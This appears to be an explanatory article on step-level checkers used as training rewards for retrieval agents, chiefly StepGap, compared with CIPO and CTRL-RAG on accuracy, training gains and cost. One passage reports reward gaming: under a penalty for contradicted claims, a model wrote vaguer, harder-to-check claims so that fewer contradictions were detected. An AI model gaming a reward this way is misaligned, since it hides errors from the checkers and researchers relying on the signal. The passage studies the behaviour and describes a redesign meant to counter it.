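Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and sound steps, is a better guide because flagging every step as faulty scores only 50%. The paper reports 60.6% for StepGap, although StepGap's precision and recall imply about 65%. For the version with only a language model, precision and recall imply about 63%.

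StepGap also flagged at least one step in 12 of the 13 questions with correct final answers and 56 of the 69 with wrong ones. Ji and colleagues interpret those 12 answers as right by luck. Some may have been, but a checker with this error rate would also flag many correct steps.

As a training reward, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average exact match over three multi-hop datasets from 32.1 to 35.4, with three random seeds for each version. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 28.1 to 25.4 with the same settings, which Ji and colleagues had tuned on Qwen. When they penalized every contradicted claim, the model gamed the reward by writing vaguer claims that were harder to check, which made contradictions rarer. Their final version gives a small bonus for a contradiction that the checker detects and a larger one if the model then retracts it.

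A StepGap training run needed about 72,000 calls to GPT-4.1-mini, which cost about $22. A smaller checker trained to imitate the original removes the need for these calls and keeps 87% of the original's F1. The likelihood gap needs extra passes through the policy but no second model. Unlike CTRL-RAG, however, StepGap doesn't need labels for supporting documents.

StepGap can't detect whether an answer came from the documents. If an agent remembers that Utzon was born in Copenhagen and then finds his biography, the step passes because the evidence implies the claim. CIPO would give such a step little credit if the agent had already written its guess.

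There seems to be no published test in which the same model trains on the likelihood gap in one run and on an entailment, overlap or StepGap reward in another. Comparing gains across papers is a poor substitute because the measures, datasets and training questions differ. StepGap's gain of 3.3 points is in exact match on three datasets, while CIPO's gain of 7.5 is in word overlap on seven.
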